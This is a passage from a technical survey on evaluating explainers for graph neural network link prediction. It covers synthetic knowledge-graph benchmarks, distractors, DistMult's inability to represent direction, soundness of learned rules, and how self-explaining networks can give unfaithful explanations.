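Zhang and colleagues trained an R-GCN to predict the "likes" links in both datasets. They used these links only as prediction targets, so the network passed messages along the other links, and all the evidence for a test link stayed in the input graph.

In one example from AugCitation, the network predicts that the author Vipin Kumar would like a paper on planning bicycle corridors. PaGE-Link explains this with a path of three links. Kumar wrote an earlier paper with Shashi Shekhar, who also wrote the recommended one. The middle link, between Shekhar and the earlier paper, touches neither Kumar nor the recommended paper, so a search restricted to links that touch one of those two would miss it.

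PaGE-Link first prunes the computation graph by repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than $k$ links, except for the two endpoints. It then learns a mask as GNNExplainer does, with an extra term in the objective. This term raises the weights of links on the five best paths between the endpoints and lowers all others. The score of a path $p$ is

$$\text{Score}(p) = \sum_{(u,v) \in p} \left[ \log \sigma(M_{uv}) - \log D_v \right]$$

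where $\sigma(M_{uv})$ is the current weight of the link from $u$ to $v$, and $D_v$ is the degree of $v$. No term is above zero, so each extra link usually lowers the score, and passing through a node with many links lowers it a lot.

Zhang and colleagues compared PaGE-Link with versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer that they had adapted to graphs with several link types. PGExplainer trains a second network to predict the mask. One measure was AUC. Another was the *path hit rate*, the share of predictions for which the highest-weighted links include at least one complete ground-truth path:

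| Dataset | Measure | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugCitation | AUC | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.928 |
| | Hit rate, top 10 links | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| | Hit rate, top 50 links | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.194 |
| | Hit rate, top 200 links | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.645 |
| UserItemAttr | AUC | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.954 |
| | Hit rate, top 10 links | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.163 |
| | Hit rate, top 50 links | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.705 |
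| | Hit rate, top 200 links | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.907 |

On AugCitation, GNNExplainer has a respectable AUC of 0.829, yet its top 50 links contain a complete path for only 0.2% of predictions. PaGE-Link's mask has an AUC of 0.928 but almost never has a complete path in its top ten links. Easy distractors inflate the AUC, as described earlier, because a ground truth has at most 15 links while the computation graph can have thousands. The hit rates understate what a PaGE-Link user would see, because they are computed from the mask rather than from the paths the method returns. When Zhang and colleagues scored those paths, the hit rate reached 1 for a large enough number of paths.

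The comparison favours PaGE-Link because its formula gives higher scores to the kind of path that the builders planted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two three-link paths differ only in the field of study they pass through, and that one field has 4 links and the other has 300. With equal mask weights, the path through the smaller field scores higher. Because no weight can exceed 1, the path through the larger field can score higher only if the weights along the other path multiply to less than 4/300, or about 0.013. If the R-GCN had relied on a broad field such as computer science, PaGE-Link would tend to hide this, and would score better on the benchmark as a result.

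Zhang and colleagues don't report a baseline that runs the path search with all mask weights equal, which would remove the network's influence. Without it, we can't tell how much of PaGE-Link's lead comes from what it learned about the network. The researchers also asked people to choose the best of the three explanations, and 78.79% of 340 answers favoured PaGE-Link, which is evidence that people find short paths plausible.

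### More distractors

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, varied the number of links while keeping the number of nodes at 1,000. Their links have no labels. The generator connects two nodes if each resembles some of the other's neighbours, both in its features and in its position in the graph, and it records those neighbours as the explanation. The table shows how often the top-ranked neighbour was a correct one:

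| Graph | Links | Average neighbours per node | Random choice | GNNExplainer | ILP-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 4,243 | 8.5 | 30.6% | 24.5% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 9,576 | 19.2 | 26.4% | 27.2% | 81.3% |
| Dense | 19,826 | 39.7 | 12.8% | 29.9% | 79.1% |

GNNExplainer's scores need to be compared with the random column, because viewed alone they make it look as if distractors had no effect. As the graph became denser, the share of neighbours that were correct fell from 31% to 13%, while GNNExplainer's score barely changed, so it improved relative to chance. It was worse than a random choice on the sparse graph, 0.8 points better on the medium one, and more than twice as good on the dense one. Zhu and colleagues describe it as only slightly better than random, which doesn't fit the dense graph.

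ILP-GNN, Zhu and colleagues' own method, is a self-explaining network. For each pair of nodes, it selects a few neighbours, computes its prediction from them, and returns them as the explanation. It selects neighbours by feature similarity and closeness in the graph, the same two properties that the generator used to create the links. As with PaGE-Link, its high scores partly reflect this match.

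Surprisingly, ILP-GNN did worst on the graph with the fewest distractors, which may be partly due to how the data was split. For testing and validation, Zhu and colleagues randomly set aside half of the links that had recorded explanations. If this removed links to the correct neighbours from the input graph, nodes with few neighbours would have been affected most.

The type of distractor matters as well as the number. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) gives an example with five nodes, in which a simple model predicts a link between $a$ and $b$. Node $a$ has three neighbours, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The model adds the average of the neighbours' features to $a$'s own and computes the cosine similarity between $a$ and $b$, which depends only on the angle between their vectors. With all three neighbours, the similarity is 0.71.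 Removing the link to $x$ lowers it to 0.51, removing the link to $y$ raises it to 0.86, and removing the link to $z$ changes nothing. If the ground truth contains only $x$, then $y$ and $z$ are both distractors, but an explainer that returned $y$ would have found something that affects the prediction, because the model uses $y$ as evidence against the link.

In a knowledge graph, the hardest distractors are probably those that look like the evidence. The triple (Anne of Austria, hasParent, Margaret of Austria) differs only in its object from a correct triple in the great-grandparent example. A triple about Anne's marriage should be easier to rule out, because the rule doesn't use its relation.

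Borile and colleagues also tested four explainers on two kinds of random graph with unlabelled links. In a Watts-Strogatz graph, most nodes are linked to their nearest neighbours on a ring, and the correct explanation for a link is the pair of links that complete a triangle with it. In one atypical example, GNNExplainer marked most of the computation graph as important, but its results over the whole test set were similar to those of the other explainers.

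In a stochastic block model, nodes belong to groups, and two nodes in the same group are likely to be linked. The correct explanation then includes many links within the group. GNNExplainer missed many of these links, although it left out more of the distractors than the other methods did. The size of the correct explanation can therefore change which mistake an explainer makes, so benchmark builders should hold that size fixed when they vary the number of distractors.

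Benchmark designers should also hold the network's scoring formula fixed. When Borile and colleagues replaced the inner product of the two node vectors with cosine similarity, the quality of the explanations dropped sharply. Under cosine similarity, two nodes can become more similar as the explainer hides information about them, so the best explanation for GNNExplainer could be an empty one.

### Links that break the rule

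Different kinds of noise test different abilities. A builder can add one kind by leaving out some of the links that a rule implies, which gives the rule a confidence below 1. This mainly affects the network. If many people with a known grandparent lack the hasGrandparent link, the rule predicts that link less reliably, and the network may rely on other patterns. Reporting the network's accuracy on the rule-generated links at each noise level helps show whether a lower explanation score comes from the network or the explainer.

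A builder can also add links that have no reason behind them. The Watts-Strogatz generator does this by reconnecting a small share of links at random. Borile and colleagues left these links out of the scoring, which is sensible, since they have no correct explanation. They could still be used in a separate test of whether GNNExplainer, which looks for a mask for any link it receives, produces weights that look as confident for a random link as for a rule-generated one. If they do, a confident explanation doesn't indicate that a good reason exists.

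Sometimes the reason for a link is missing from the graph. In UserItemAttr, many users buy an item because of a secret preference, which the generator deletes before training. Zhang and colleagues test explainers only on "likes" links, whose reasons remain in the graph. Testing them on "buys" links would show how they behave when the real cause is missing, which must often happen with real data.

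False base facts cause more trouble because they can make the record of correct explanations incomplete. In the earlier example with eight triples, the link between the Grand Dauphin and his grandfather Louis XIII has one derivation, through Louis XIV. Suppose the builder adds the false triple (Maria Theresa, hasParent, Louis XIII). The Grand Dauphin is also Maria Theresa's son, so the link now has a second derivation through her, which is missing from the old record.

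The remedy is to search for derivations again after adding the noise. This search should only record new derivations of existing links. If it also added new conclusions to the graph, the false facts would produce more false facts.

### Larger graphs

A larger graph does not necessarily make links harder to explain. Adding an unrelated family leaves a link's computation graph unchanged, and may even improve explanations by giving the network more training examples of each rule. A very small graph could produce bad explanations just because it has too few examples for the network to learn from.

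More links per node make a much bigger difference. If every node has $d$ links and few of them lead back to the same nodes, about $d^2$ links lie within two steps of a node. Using the average number of links per node in Zhu and colleagues' graphs, this is about 72 links for the sparse graph and almost 1,600 for the dense one, although both have 1,000 nodes. To test size separately, a builder can increase the number of nodes while keeping the number of links per node constant. ShapeGGen, the graph generator from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, lets researchers vary the size of a graph, how its links are distributed among the nodes, and whether linked nodes tend to be alike. But it produces node-classification tasks, so it does not directly test explanations of predicted links.

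Size also affects running time. GNNExplainer's time per explanation grows in proportion to the number of links in the computation graph. PGExplainer has to train on links from the entire graph before it can explain anything. Zhang and colleagues timed PaGE-Link on ten synthetic graphs and found that its running time grew linearly as the computation graph went from 20 to 5,500 links.

Methods often achieve such speeds by discarding part of the graph, which can remove the evidence. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) ran PaGE-Link on four standard knowledge graphs with no planted explanations. It removed nodes with more than 30 links on FB15k-237 and more than 200 on the other three, and stopped each path search after three seconds. If a prediction depends on a path through a country or a profession with thousands of links, PaGE-Link can't find that path with these settings, just as Kelpie can't find a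 triple that doesn't touch the subject. AugCitation and UserItemAttr would not reveal this problem, because their ground truth excludes paths through such nodes. A builder could expose it by planting some derivations that go through nodes with many links.

Adjustable datasets also make published scores harder to compare. As *GRainsaCK* points out, the statistics of FRUNI and FTREE depend on how the user configures the generator, so two papers could both report results on FTREE but use very different graphs. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by two of the dataset's three authors, argues that inconsistent evaluations in this field make it hard to reproduce results or compare studies. Comparing results on a generated dataset requires at least the generator's settings and random seed, or a copy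 of the graph.

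## Does the model use the rule that was planted?

An explainer should identify why the network predicted a link, which may differ from the planted rule that makes the link true. If the network relied on a shortcut instead, a faithful explainer will return the triples behind the shortcut, and the benchmark will count them as wrong.

Suppose Anne of Austria is the object of 20 other hasGrandparent triples in the training graph. Training could then give her a vector that scores highly as a grandparent of almost anyone. The network would correctly accept the link to Marie Anne without using Marie Anne's parents. An explainer that returned some of those 20 triples would be right about the network but have a Jaccard score of 0, while one that always returned the two hasParent triples would score 1.

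### The pitfalls of comparing to ground truth

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this objection to tests of GNN explainers in general in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Khan and Mobaraki list four main pitfalls in their 2023 tutorial on interpreting GNNs: bias, redundant evidence, a weak network and a misaligned architecture. All four pitfalls have counterparts in knowledge graphs.

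Bias arises because a network that classifies candidates as true or false needs evidence for only one of the two answers. To decide whether two people are married, it could learn signs that they are not, such as a hasParent triple between them, and accept every other pair. No triple would then support a predicted marriage, but the benchmark would still expect the explainer to return the triple that states the same marriage in the other direction.

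A graph may contain redundant evidence, such as both hasParent and hasChild triples, and the network may rely on only the hasChild triples. A benchmark that records every derivation, as FrenchRoyalty-200k does, will accept an explanation made of hasChild triples, but it will also accept one made of hasParent triples, which the network did not use.

A weak network has learned the rule badly or not at all, and predicts many links correctly for other reasons, as with Anne's 20 other grandchildren. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* warns that a weak predictor may use an entirely different rationale, in which case the ground truth can't be used to assess its explanations. The R-GCN's accuracy on the Royalty datasets, 0.70 to 0.80, is low enough that this could be happening there.

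A network whose architecture is misaligned with the planted rule cannot follow that rule even with perfect training. For example, a two-layer R-GCN cannot collect all the evidence from a chain of five triples.

The one-line lookup for marriages illustrates a further problem, a ground truth so simple that a method can recover it without consulting the network.

The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* also contains three experiments that Faber and colleagues designed, called infection, community and saturation. The saturation experiment covers negative evidence, meaning facts that count against a prediction. Ordinary if-then rules have no place for such facts. A triple recording that Anne was Marie Anne's sister would be a good reason to doubt that Anne was her grandmother, but no derivation would include it.

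### DistMult cannot represent direction

We can prove one case of misalignment: DistMult gives a triple and its reversal the same score, and so does any R-GCN that uses it. Let $z_X$ and $z_Y$ be the vectors that an R-GCN computes for two nodes, and $w_r$ the vector of relation $r$. The network computes $z_X$ from the graph and its own weights, so the vector is the same whether $X$ is the subject or the object of the candidate triple. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter,

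$$f(X, r, Y) = \sum_k z_{X,k} \, w_{r,k} \, z_{Y,k} = \sum_k z_{Y,k} \, w_{r,k} \, z_{X,k} = f(Y, r, X)$$

This holds for every graph, number of layers and setting of the weights, so more data or longer training cannot change it.

The network therefore accepts both directions of a link or neither, whatever cut-off it uses. Nobody is the grandparent of their own grandparent, so the network gets one of the two directions wrong for every true hasGrandparent link. On a test set of true links and their reversals, its accuracy would be exactly 50%. The same applies to hasSuccessor, apart from rare cases such as Henry VI and Edward IV of England, who each succeeded the other.

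A network can have respectable accuracy on grandparents without distinguishing the older person from the younger. A test with randomly made false triples would seldom reveal this, because a random person is unlikely to be the subject's grandchild. Halliwell and colleagues give DistMult as an example of an R-GCN output layer. If they used it in their Royalty tests, the network could not represent three of the four rules whose explanations they scored.

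The symmetry proves that the network does not follow the planted rule in these cases, but the planted triples may still be the right explanation. Such a network can learn at most a rule without direction about grandparents, such as "these two people are two parent steps apart", and this weaker rule still depends on both hasParent triples.

Marriages really are symmetric, but they present a different problem. When training raises the score of (Richeza of Poland, hasSpouse, Albert III), it raises the score of the reversed triple by exactly the same amount. The network's weights may already contain what it needs to predict the reversed triple, so removing the original from the input graph might make little difference. GNNExplainer, which varies only the input, could miss a triple that mattered a great deal during training. ExplaiNE estimates how a weaker link would have changed the trained vectors,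 so in principle it could find that triple.

One way to remove the restriction is to replace the vector $w_r$ with a full matrix $M_r$ and compute the score as $z_X^T M_r z_Y$. For example, with vectors of length 2, let $M_r$ have a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If $z_X = (1, 0)$ and $z_Y = (0, 1)$, the score is 1 from X to Y and 0 from Y to X. This requires $d^2$ numbers per relation instead of $d$. Benchmark builders who keep DistMult should at least add reversed triples to the test set, so that readers can see what the network cannot do.

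### Links that the network got wrong

When a network rejects a true link, it makes little sense to score an explainer against the benchmark's derivation of that link, because the derivation supports a conclusion the network didn't reach. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) excluded such cases by computing explanation scores only on graphs that the network had classified correctly. Halliwell and colleagues don't say how they handled them.

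The published figures limit how much the network's rejection of true links could have lowered the explainer's score. GNNExplainer's Jaccard score on grandparent links was 0.133, and the R-GCN's accuracy was 0.75. If the network rejected a quarter of the true links and the explainer scored 0 on all of them, the explainer's average on the rest would be 0.133/0.75, or about 0.18. The accuracy figure may include false candidates, so the share of rejected links could be larger. If half of the candidates were false and every error concerned a true link, the network would have rejected half of the true links, and the explainer's average on the rest would be about 0.27. Even then, most of the gap between the explainer's score and a perfect one would remain.

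Leaving out the errors is still good practice, but it doesn't remove the links that the network got right for the wrong reason.

### Near-perfect accuracy without the rule

High accuracy may not show that a network uses the planted rules, even when the test links follow from them. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, tested this on versions of Liu and colleagues' LogInfer benchmarks. They call a rule *sound* for a network if the network predicts everything the rule implies, on every possible graph. In symbols, $T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D)$ for every set of facts $D$, where $T_r(D)$ contains the rule's conclusions and $T_N(D)$ the network's predictions.

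On WN-sym, a version of WordNet with the consequences of symmetric rules added, the R-GCN's accuracy was 98.95%. Yet Morris and colleagues proved that no rule, planted or not, was sound for it. The same was true of every R-GCN they trained in the ordinary way.

The proof uses negative weights. It starts with facts that satisfy a rule's conditions and attaches a chain of new entities to the node where the prediction is made, then adds $d$ more entities at the far end of the chain. If the weights along the chain combine to a negative number, each of these $d$ entities lowers the score. Suppose the rule's conditions give a score of 3, the cut-off is 1, and each added entity subtracts 0.01. With more than 200 added entities, the network no longer makes the prediction, although the rule's conditions still hold. Morris and colleagues searched for such chains with 1,000 random samples per network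 and found one for every relation.

They then trained networks of the same design, setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Adding facts to the graph can never lower such a network's scores, which makes soundness easy to check. If the network reaches the rule's conclusion from the rule's conditions alone, it will also reach it in any larger graph that contains those conditions.

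| Dataset | Ordinary R-GCN: accuracy | Planted rules sound | No negative weights: accuracy | Planted rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 0% | 98.75% | 100% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 0% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 0% | 97.47% | 54.05% |
| WordNet, hierarchy with exceptions | 89.0% | 0% | 66.87% | 52% |

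The last row mixes ordinary rules with rules that have exceptions, of the form "if R(x, y) holds and S(y, z) does not, then T(x, y)". Its soundness figures cover only the ordinary rules. A network without negative weights can't learn an exception, because no fact can lower its scores, and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

Soundness is a very strict standard. The counterexamples may need hundreds of odd facts that no real graph contains, so a network could fail this test and still follow a rule perfectly on every graph that anyone would give it. The zeros in the table show that the recorded triples don't guarantee the prediction, because other facts can cancel it, but the R-GCN may still have used the reversed triple when it made its predictions on WN-sym.

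The networks also differ from the one in the Royalty tests. Morris and colleagues gave each pair of entities its own node, summed the messages instead of averaging them, and left the use of DistMult to future work.

### The same accuracy, a different network

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average the messages from a node's neighbours under each relation, as the original R-GCN does. They again allowed no negative weights. On WN-sym, these networks also reached 100% accuracy, but they had only two sound rules in total over five training runs, an average of 0.4 per network.

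The cause is the averaging. Under the rule that anyone with a royal parent is royal, a person whose only parent is royal has an average over parents of 1. Adding 99 parents who are not royal lowers the average to 0.01, and adding more brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Soundness covers every possible graph, including those where a person has 100 parents or more. The rule can therefore be sound only if the network also classifies a person as royal when none of their parents are, which would make the real rule "anyone with a parent is royal".

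Morris and Horrocks prove that this happens to a broad class of rules without exceptions. In their link-prediction setup, every sound rule in this class reduces to simpler ones that use only relations between the same two entities, in the same order. The symmetric rule reverses the order and the grandparent rule involves a third person, so neither has this form. Under one rule that was sound on WN-sym but had not been planted, X and Y are derivationally related if X has part Y and is similar to Y.

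A non-negative network that adds up messages and one that averages them can therefore both get every test link on WN-sym right, which makes them indistinguishable by accuracy alone. Yet all the planted rules are sound for the first network and almost none are sound for the second.

On other data, Morris and Horrocks found sound rules with no conditions. One of them, from LUBM, the artificial dataset about universities, classifies everything as a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so they receive no messages that could identify them. The networks had an average of two such rules on LUBM and 29 on FB237v1, a dataset drawn from Freebase. If the network predicts a relation for any two entities it can consider, no fact is responsible for the prediction, and the correct explanation is the empty set. This is the bias pitfall in a trained network. An explainer that returned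 nothing would be faithful, but its recall would be 0 and its precision undefined.

### Deleting the planted evidence

One remedy is to check whether the network depends on the derivation before scoring any explainer. With an R-GCN, this requires no retraining:

1. Score the link on the full graph.
2. Delete the derivation and score the link again.
3. Put the derivation back, delete the same number of similar triples that play no part in it, and score the link a third time.

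If the prediction disappears in step 2 but not in step 3, it probably depended on the derivation. For the link between Marie Anne and Anne of Austria, step 2 would delete the two hasParent triples through Louis XIV. Step 3 could delete the triples for Louis XIV's father and for Marie Anne's mother. The benchmark can then score explainers only on links that pass this test.

The check is too strict when a fact has more than one derivation, because deleting one may not change the prediction even though the network uses it. Deleting every recorded derivation at once would solve this if the record is complete.

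Averaging also distorts the result. Louis XIV has two parents in the graph, so the R-GCN gives each parent's message a weight of one half. Deleting the triple for Anne of Austria removes her message and doubles the weight of Louis XIII's. The change in score combines both effects, which is one reason to include the third step.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) criticises removal tests more generally because they judge a network on graphs unlike those it was trained on. The score may drop because the graph is unfamiliar, regardless of what the deleted links meant. *GInX-Eval* also compares explainers with three reference rankings. "Truth" ranks links by the ground truth, "Inverse" reverses that ranking, and "Random" is arbitrary. These rankings can also help test the ground truth itself. If removing the links that Truth ranks highest lowers the score no more than removing random ones, the network probably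 doesn't rely on them.

Another approach is to retrain the network after removing the links, so that the reduced graph is no longer unfamiliar. But this produces a new network, and if it still makes the same prediction, the reduced graph contains other evidence that the original network may or may not have used.

### Networks whose rules are known

Another remedy, suggested by the work on sound rules, is to test explainers on networks whose rules can be extracted. Morris and Horrocks show how to derive an exact rule for any prediction of their averaging networks. The rule lists everything within reach of the predicted node and states that it has no further neighbours under those relations. Any node with the same surroundings must get at least the same score, so the rule is sound.

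Such a rule is exact but long, with an average of 25 conditions on LUBM. When Morris and Horrocks first looked for a shorter sound rule, the average fell to 11. Some of the shorter rules are quite readable, such as "anyone who advises somebody is an assistant professor". But a rule that lists a node's complete surroundings does little to identify the facts that mattered most, which is what an explainer is supposed to do.

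A sound rule may also not be the reason for a particular prediction. If two sound rules apply to the same link, either is enough for the network to predict it, and the network combines the evidence for both. Adding an irrelevant condition to a sound rule also produces another sound rule. A benchmark based on sound rules would therefore need to keep only the shortest ones and accept any of them as an explanation.

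In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) set the weights of a GNN by hand instead of training it, so they know exactly how it works. In *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, Monti, Bajardi and colleagues (2024) had taken a similar approach to explanations based on node features.

The network of Nerini and colleagues imitates *label propagation*, in which each node adopts the majority label of its neighbours. Call the two labels red and blue. A red node starts with the vector (1, 0), a blue node with (0, 1), and an unlabelled node with (0, 0). A layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, multiplies the sum by the matrix

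$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and replaces negative numbers with zero. For a node with three red neighbours and one blue one, the sum is (3, 1). Multiplying by $W$ gives (2, −2), which becomes (2, 0). The output step subtracts the second number from the first and applies the logistic function, for a probability of 0.88 that the node is red. In a second layer, the network first scales each neighbour's vector to length 1, so that every neighbour has one vote no matter how large its own majority was.

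Nerini and colleagues call a set of links an *important subgraph* if removing the whole set lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, but removing only part of it does not. In the example, removing one red link leaves a majority of two to one, and removing two leaves a tie, so any two of the three red links form an important subgraph. The ground truth is the union of all such sets, which here is the three red links. An explainer should give every link in this union a larger weight than any link outside it.

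This handles redundancy well. No single red link is necessary, but the network does use all three, and the ground truth includes them all.

The treatment of negative evidence is more debatable. Removing the blue link in the example raises the score before the logistic function from 2 to 3, while removing a red link lowers it from 2 to 1. The effects are equal in size, but the blue link is not in the ground truth. The requirement compares the sizes of weights and ignores their signs, so an explainer that measured both effects correctly would fail it.

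Nerini and colleagues tested explainers on random graphs with 1,000 nodes and on three citation networks. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to distractors than AUC. GNNExplainer averaged 99.1% on two of the citation networks and 95.3% on the third, OGBN-ArXiv, which is larger and denser. These figures are far above its scores on the Royalty datasets, but the tests are too different to compare directly. In citation networks, linked papers usually have the same label, so a large share of the links will be in the ground truth and even a random ranking would do fairly well.

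Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could diagnose specific errors. Several explainers gave high weights to links two steps away, even when the link that would have carried their message onwards was unimportant. Nerini and colleagues corrected this with a rule that if a link is unimportant, the links leading into it are unimportant too. On OGBN-ArXiv, the rule raised the score of a method called Deconvolution from 65.7% to 96.2%.

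The benchmark covers only node classification, with link prediction mentioned as future work. A simple link-prediction version for grandparents would not be hard to build. The network would give Marie Anne the number 1 and everyone else 0, then pass each person's number to their parents twice, adding up whatever arrives. The number that reaches Anne of Austria is the number of derivations. If the network predicts the link whenever this number is at least 1, it follows exactly the planted rule, including the direction. If an explainer failed on this network, the failure could not be blamed on the network using a different rule. An explainer that succeeded might still fail on a trained R-GCN, which combines many weak signals.

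### Networks that explain themselves

Self-explaining networks, such as ILP-GNN, seem to avoid the problem by design. An *extractor* selects the explanation and a *classifier* predicts from it alone, so the explanation appears to be automatically faithful.

Azzolin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) show that a model can predict correctly while giving explanations unrelated to the planted rule. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor, which selects the explanation, can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to look at the colour of the selected node. Every prediction is correct, but every explanation consists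 of a single irrelevant node.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several well-known self-explaining designs can reach the best possible training result in this way. They also deliberately trained networks to do this by rewarding the extractor for selecting irrelevant nodes chosen in advance. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the accuracy of a design called GSAT fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%, and its explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 of 95%. Such explanations can also arise without manipulation.

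Common measures of faithfulness can miss the problem. In the example, when red nodes outnumber blue ones, the explanation is the green node. A test of sufficiency keeps only that node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue nodes still do not outnumber red ones, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. A test of necessity removes the green node, which leaves the extractor nothing to select, and the classifier can no longer make a prediction. The explanation passes both tests, although the network's prediction depended on the red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues propose a measure that combines several kinds of change to the graph, and report that it detects these explanations reliably.

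In experiments on whole graphs instead of links, they trained networks whose explanations closely matched the human-defined ground truth, even though the predictions also relied on features missing from those explanations. So an explanation's score against a planted rule, whether high or low, does not establish whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Self-explaining networks can also give different explanations when trained with different random seeds, according to *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. The paper attributes this to explanations that include more than they need to, and finds that combining several networks reduces the problem.

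### When the planted reason is a fair standard

A reasonable answer to the objection is that if a network predicts new links correctly, and the derivation is the only place in the graph with the information needed to do so, the network must have used the derivation. The Royalty datasets come closer to this condition by allowing only one explanation per link, and LogInfer does so by planting nonsensical rules.

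*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some experimental support too. It ranked explainers in two ways on three datasets with known explanations, two of which contain planted shapes. One ranking used the ground truth, and the other combined tests of whether an explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The rankings agreed closely, which suggests that the networks relied on the planted shapes to a large extent. However, the graphs had no labelled relations, and Azzolin and colleagues include both tests in the families of measures that can fail to detect their unfaithful explanations.

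The argument requires high accuracy, including on false candidates that only the full rule can exclude. The Royalty results don't meet this condition. False candidates like those in LogInfer, where fathers are labelled as mothers, are a better test.

It also requires that no other evidence exists, which is harder to establish. Even when the graph contains no alternative derivation, the DistMult formula can give the reversed marriage a high score without using the input graph. Popular grandparents provide another shortcut in a graph with many families. The deletion check can detect both shortcuts, because the prediction would remain after the derivation was deleted.

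Comparing explainers on the same network keeps the shortcuts the same, but the comparison is fair only if a shortcut lowers every explainer's score equally. A shortcut would not lower the score of a method that looks up the planted rule without examining the network, so that method would score higher than a more faithful one.

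## Do scores on synthetic graphs carry over to real ones?

Suppose an R-GCN does use the planted rule, and one explainer finds the planted triples more often than another. Someone choosing between the two for Freebase or a graph of drugs and side effects can rely on this result only if the explainers rank in the same order there, though their scores may differ.

### Four differences that could change the order

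Planted graphs usually have few relations. The Royalty datasets have three each and FrenchRoyalty-200k has six, while FB15k-237 has 237. In a family graph, most triples near a link have a relation that the planted rule uses, so an explainer gains little from using relation labels. In FB15k-237, the labels alone could rule out most distractors, and an explainer that uses them would have an advantage that the family graph would not show. Consistent with this, *RAW-Explainer* tested its method, which normally uses relation labels, without them on WN18RR, a version of WordNet with only 11 relations, and the method lost at most 0.008 on its main measure. The paper's own explanation for the small loss is that the network's entity vectors already reflect the relations.

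Planted rules also tend to have no exceptions, so one or two triples are enough to establish a link. *LP and Explanations on KG* (d'Amato, 2025) gives an example from YAGO4-20, a graph of real facts, where an embedding model predicts that the actress Gabourey Sidibe has United States nationality. Kelpie explains this prediction with three triples about films and a television series she appeared in. Kelpie++, which groups similar triples, returns six films and one series. None of these credits implies a nationality, but each makes it a little more likely. On three real graphs, removing Kelpie++'s explanations damaged predictions slightly more than removing Kelpie's. On a graph where every link has a two-triple derivation, an explainer that returns groups of seven would have poor precision, and Kelpie++ could score worse than Kelpie.

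The length of planted derivations also affects whether scores carry over. *RAW-Explainer* measured how well a network ranks the correct answer when it sees only the links within a certain distance of the query's known entity. The network was a version of NBFNet, a GNN that builds its predictions from paths. On WN18RR, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.348 with links within one step, 0.458 within three, and 0.550 within ten. On FB15k-237, it was 0.171 within two steps and 0.406 within three. Much of the useful evidence in Freebase is therefore too far away for a two-step rule to use. Kelpie considers only triples that touch the subject, so it can get a perfect score on planted marriages and still miss most of what a network uses in Freebase.

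Finally, the builders of a planted graph can make sure that the training graph contains the evidence for every test link, which nobody can do for a real graph. *LinkLogic* points out that methods trained to follow observed links depend heavily on how complete the graph is. An explainer called IMAGINE is designed to compensate for gaps by proposing missing triples. To explain (Milan, located in, Italy), it groups Milan with Rome and Paris, and from the group's links it generates (Milan, city in, Italy), along with the false (Milan, city in, France). A planted benchmark would count both as wrong, because neither is in the recorded derivation. On a real graph, the first could be a fact that somebody forgot to enter.

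It is unclear how well IMAGINE works on real graphs. d'Amato reports that it beat Kelpie and Kelpie++ in almost all cases. Barile (2025) writes in *Neural-Semantic Methods for Link Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* that it did better on the model's wrong predictions but worse on the correct ones. He suspects that the worse results are partly due to the test, which was designed for explanations made of existing facts.

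### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Without a record of correct explanations, researchers can change the training data and measure the effect on a prediction. *Explaining link prediction* (Rossi, 2022) presents two kinds of explanation that Kelpie can produce, necessary and sufficient. Lonardi and colleagues define both using a prediction's *rank*, which is one plus the number of other candidate answers that the model scores higher.

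Let $R_G$ be the rank after training on the full graph $G$, and let $X$ be a set of triples. The effectiveness of $X$ as a necessary or a sufficient explanation is

$$\Psi_{\text{nec}}(X) = R_{G \setminus X} - R_G, \qquad \Psi_{\text{suf}}(X) = R_G - R_X$$

A *necessary* explanation is the smallest set of triples that worsens the rank the most when the model is retrained without them. Suppose Anne of Austria ranks first as an answer to (Princess Marie Anne, hasGrandparent, ?) and falls to 16th when the model is retrained without the two hasParent triples. The effectiveness of those triples is 15, the number of places she fell. A *sufficient* explanation is the smallest set of triples that best preserves the rank when the model is trained on that set alone.

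A good explanation can score 0 on the removal test if other evidence also supports the prediction. The deletion check on planted graphs has the same problem, but there researchers can delete every recorded derivation at once. Real graphs have no record of derivations, so the removal test favours explainers that happen to remove several versions of the same evidence together.

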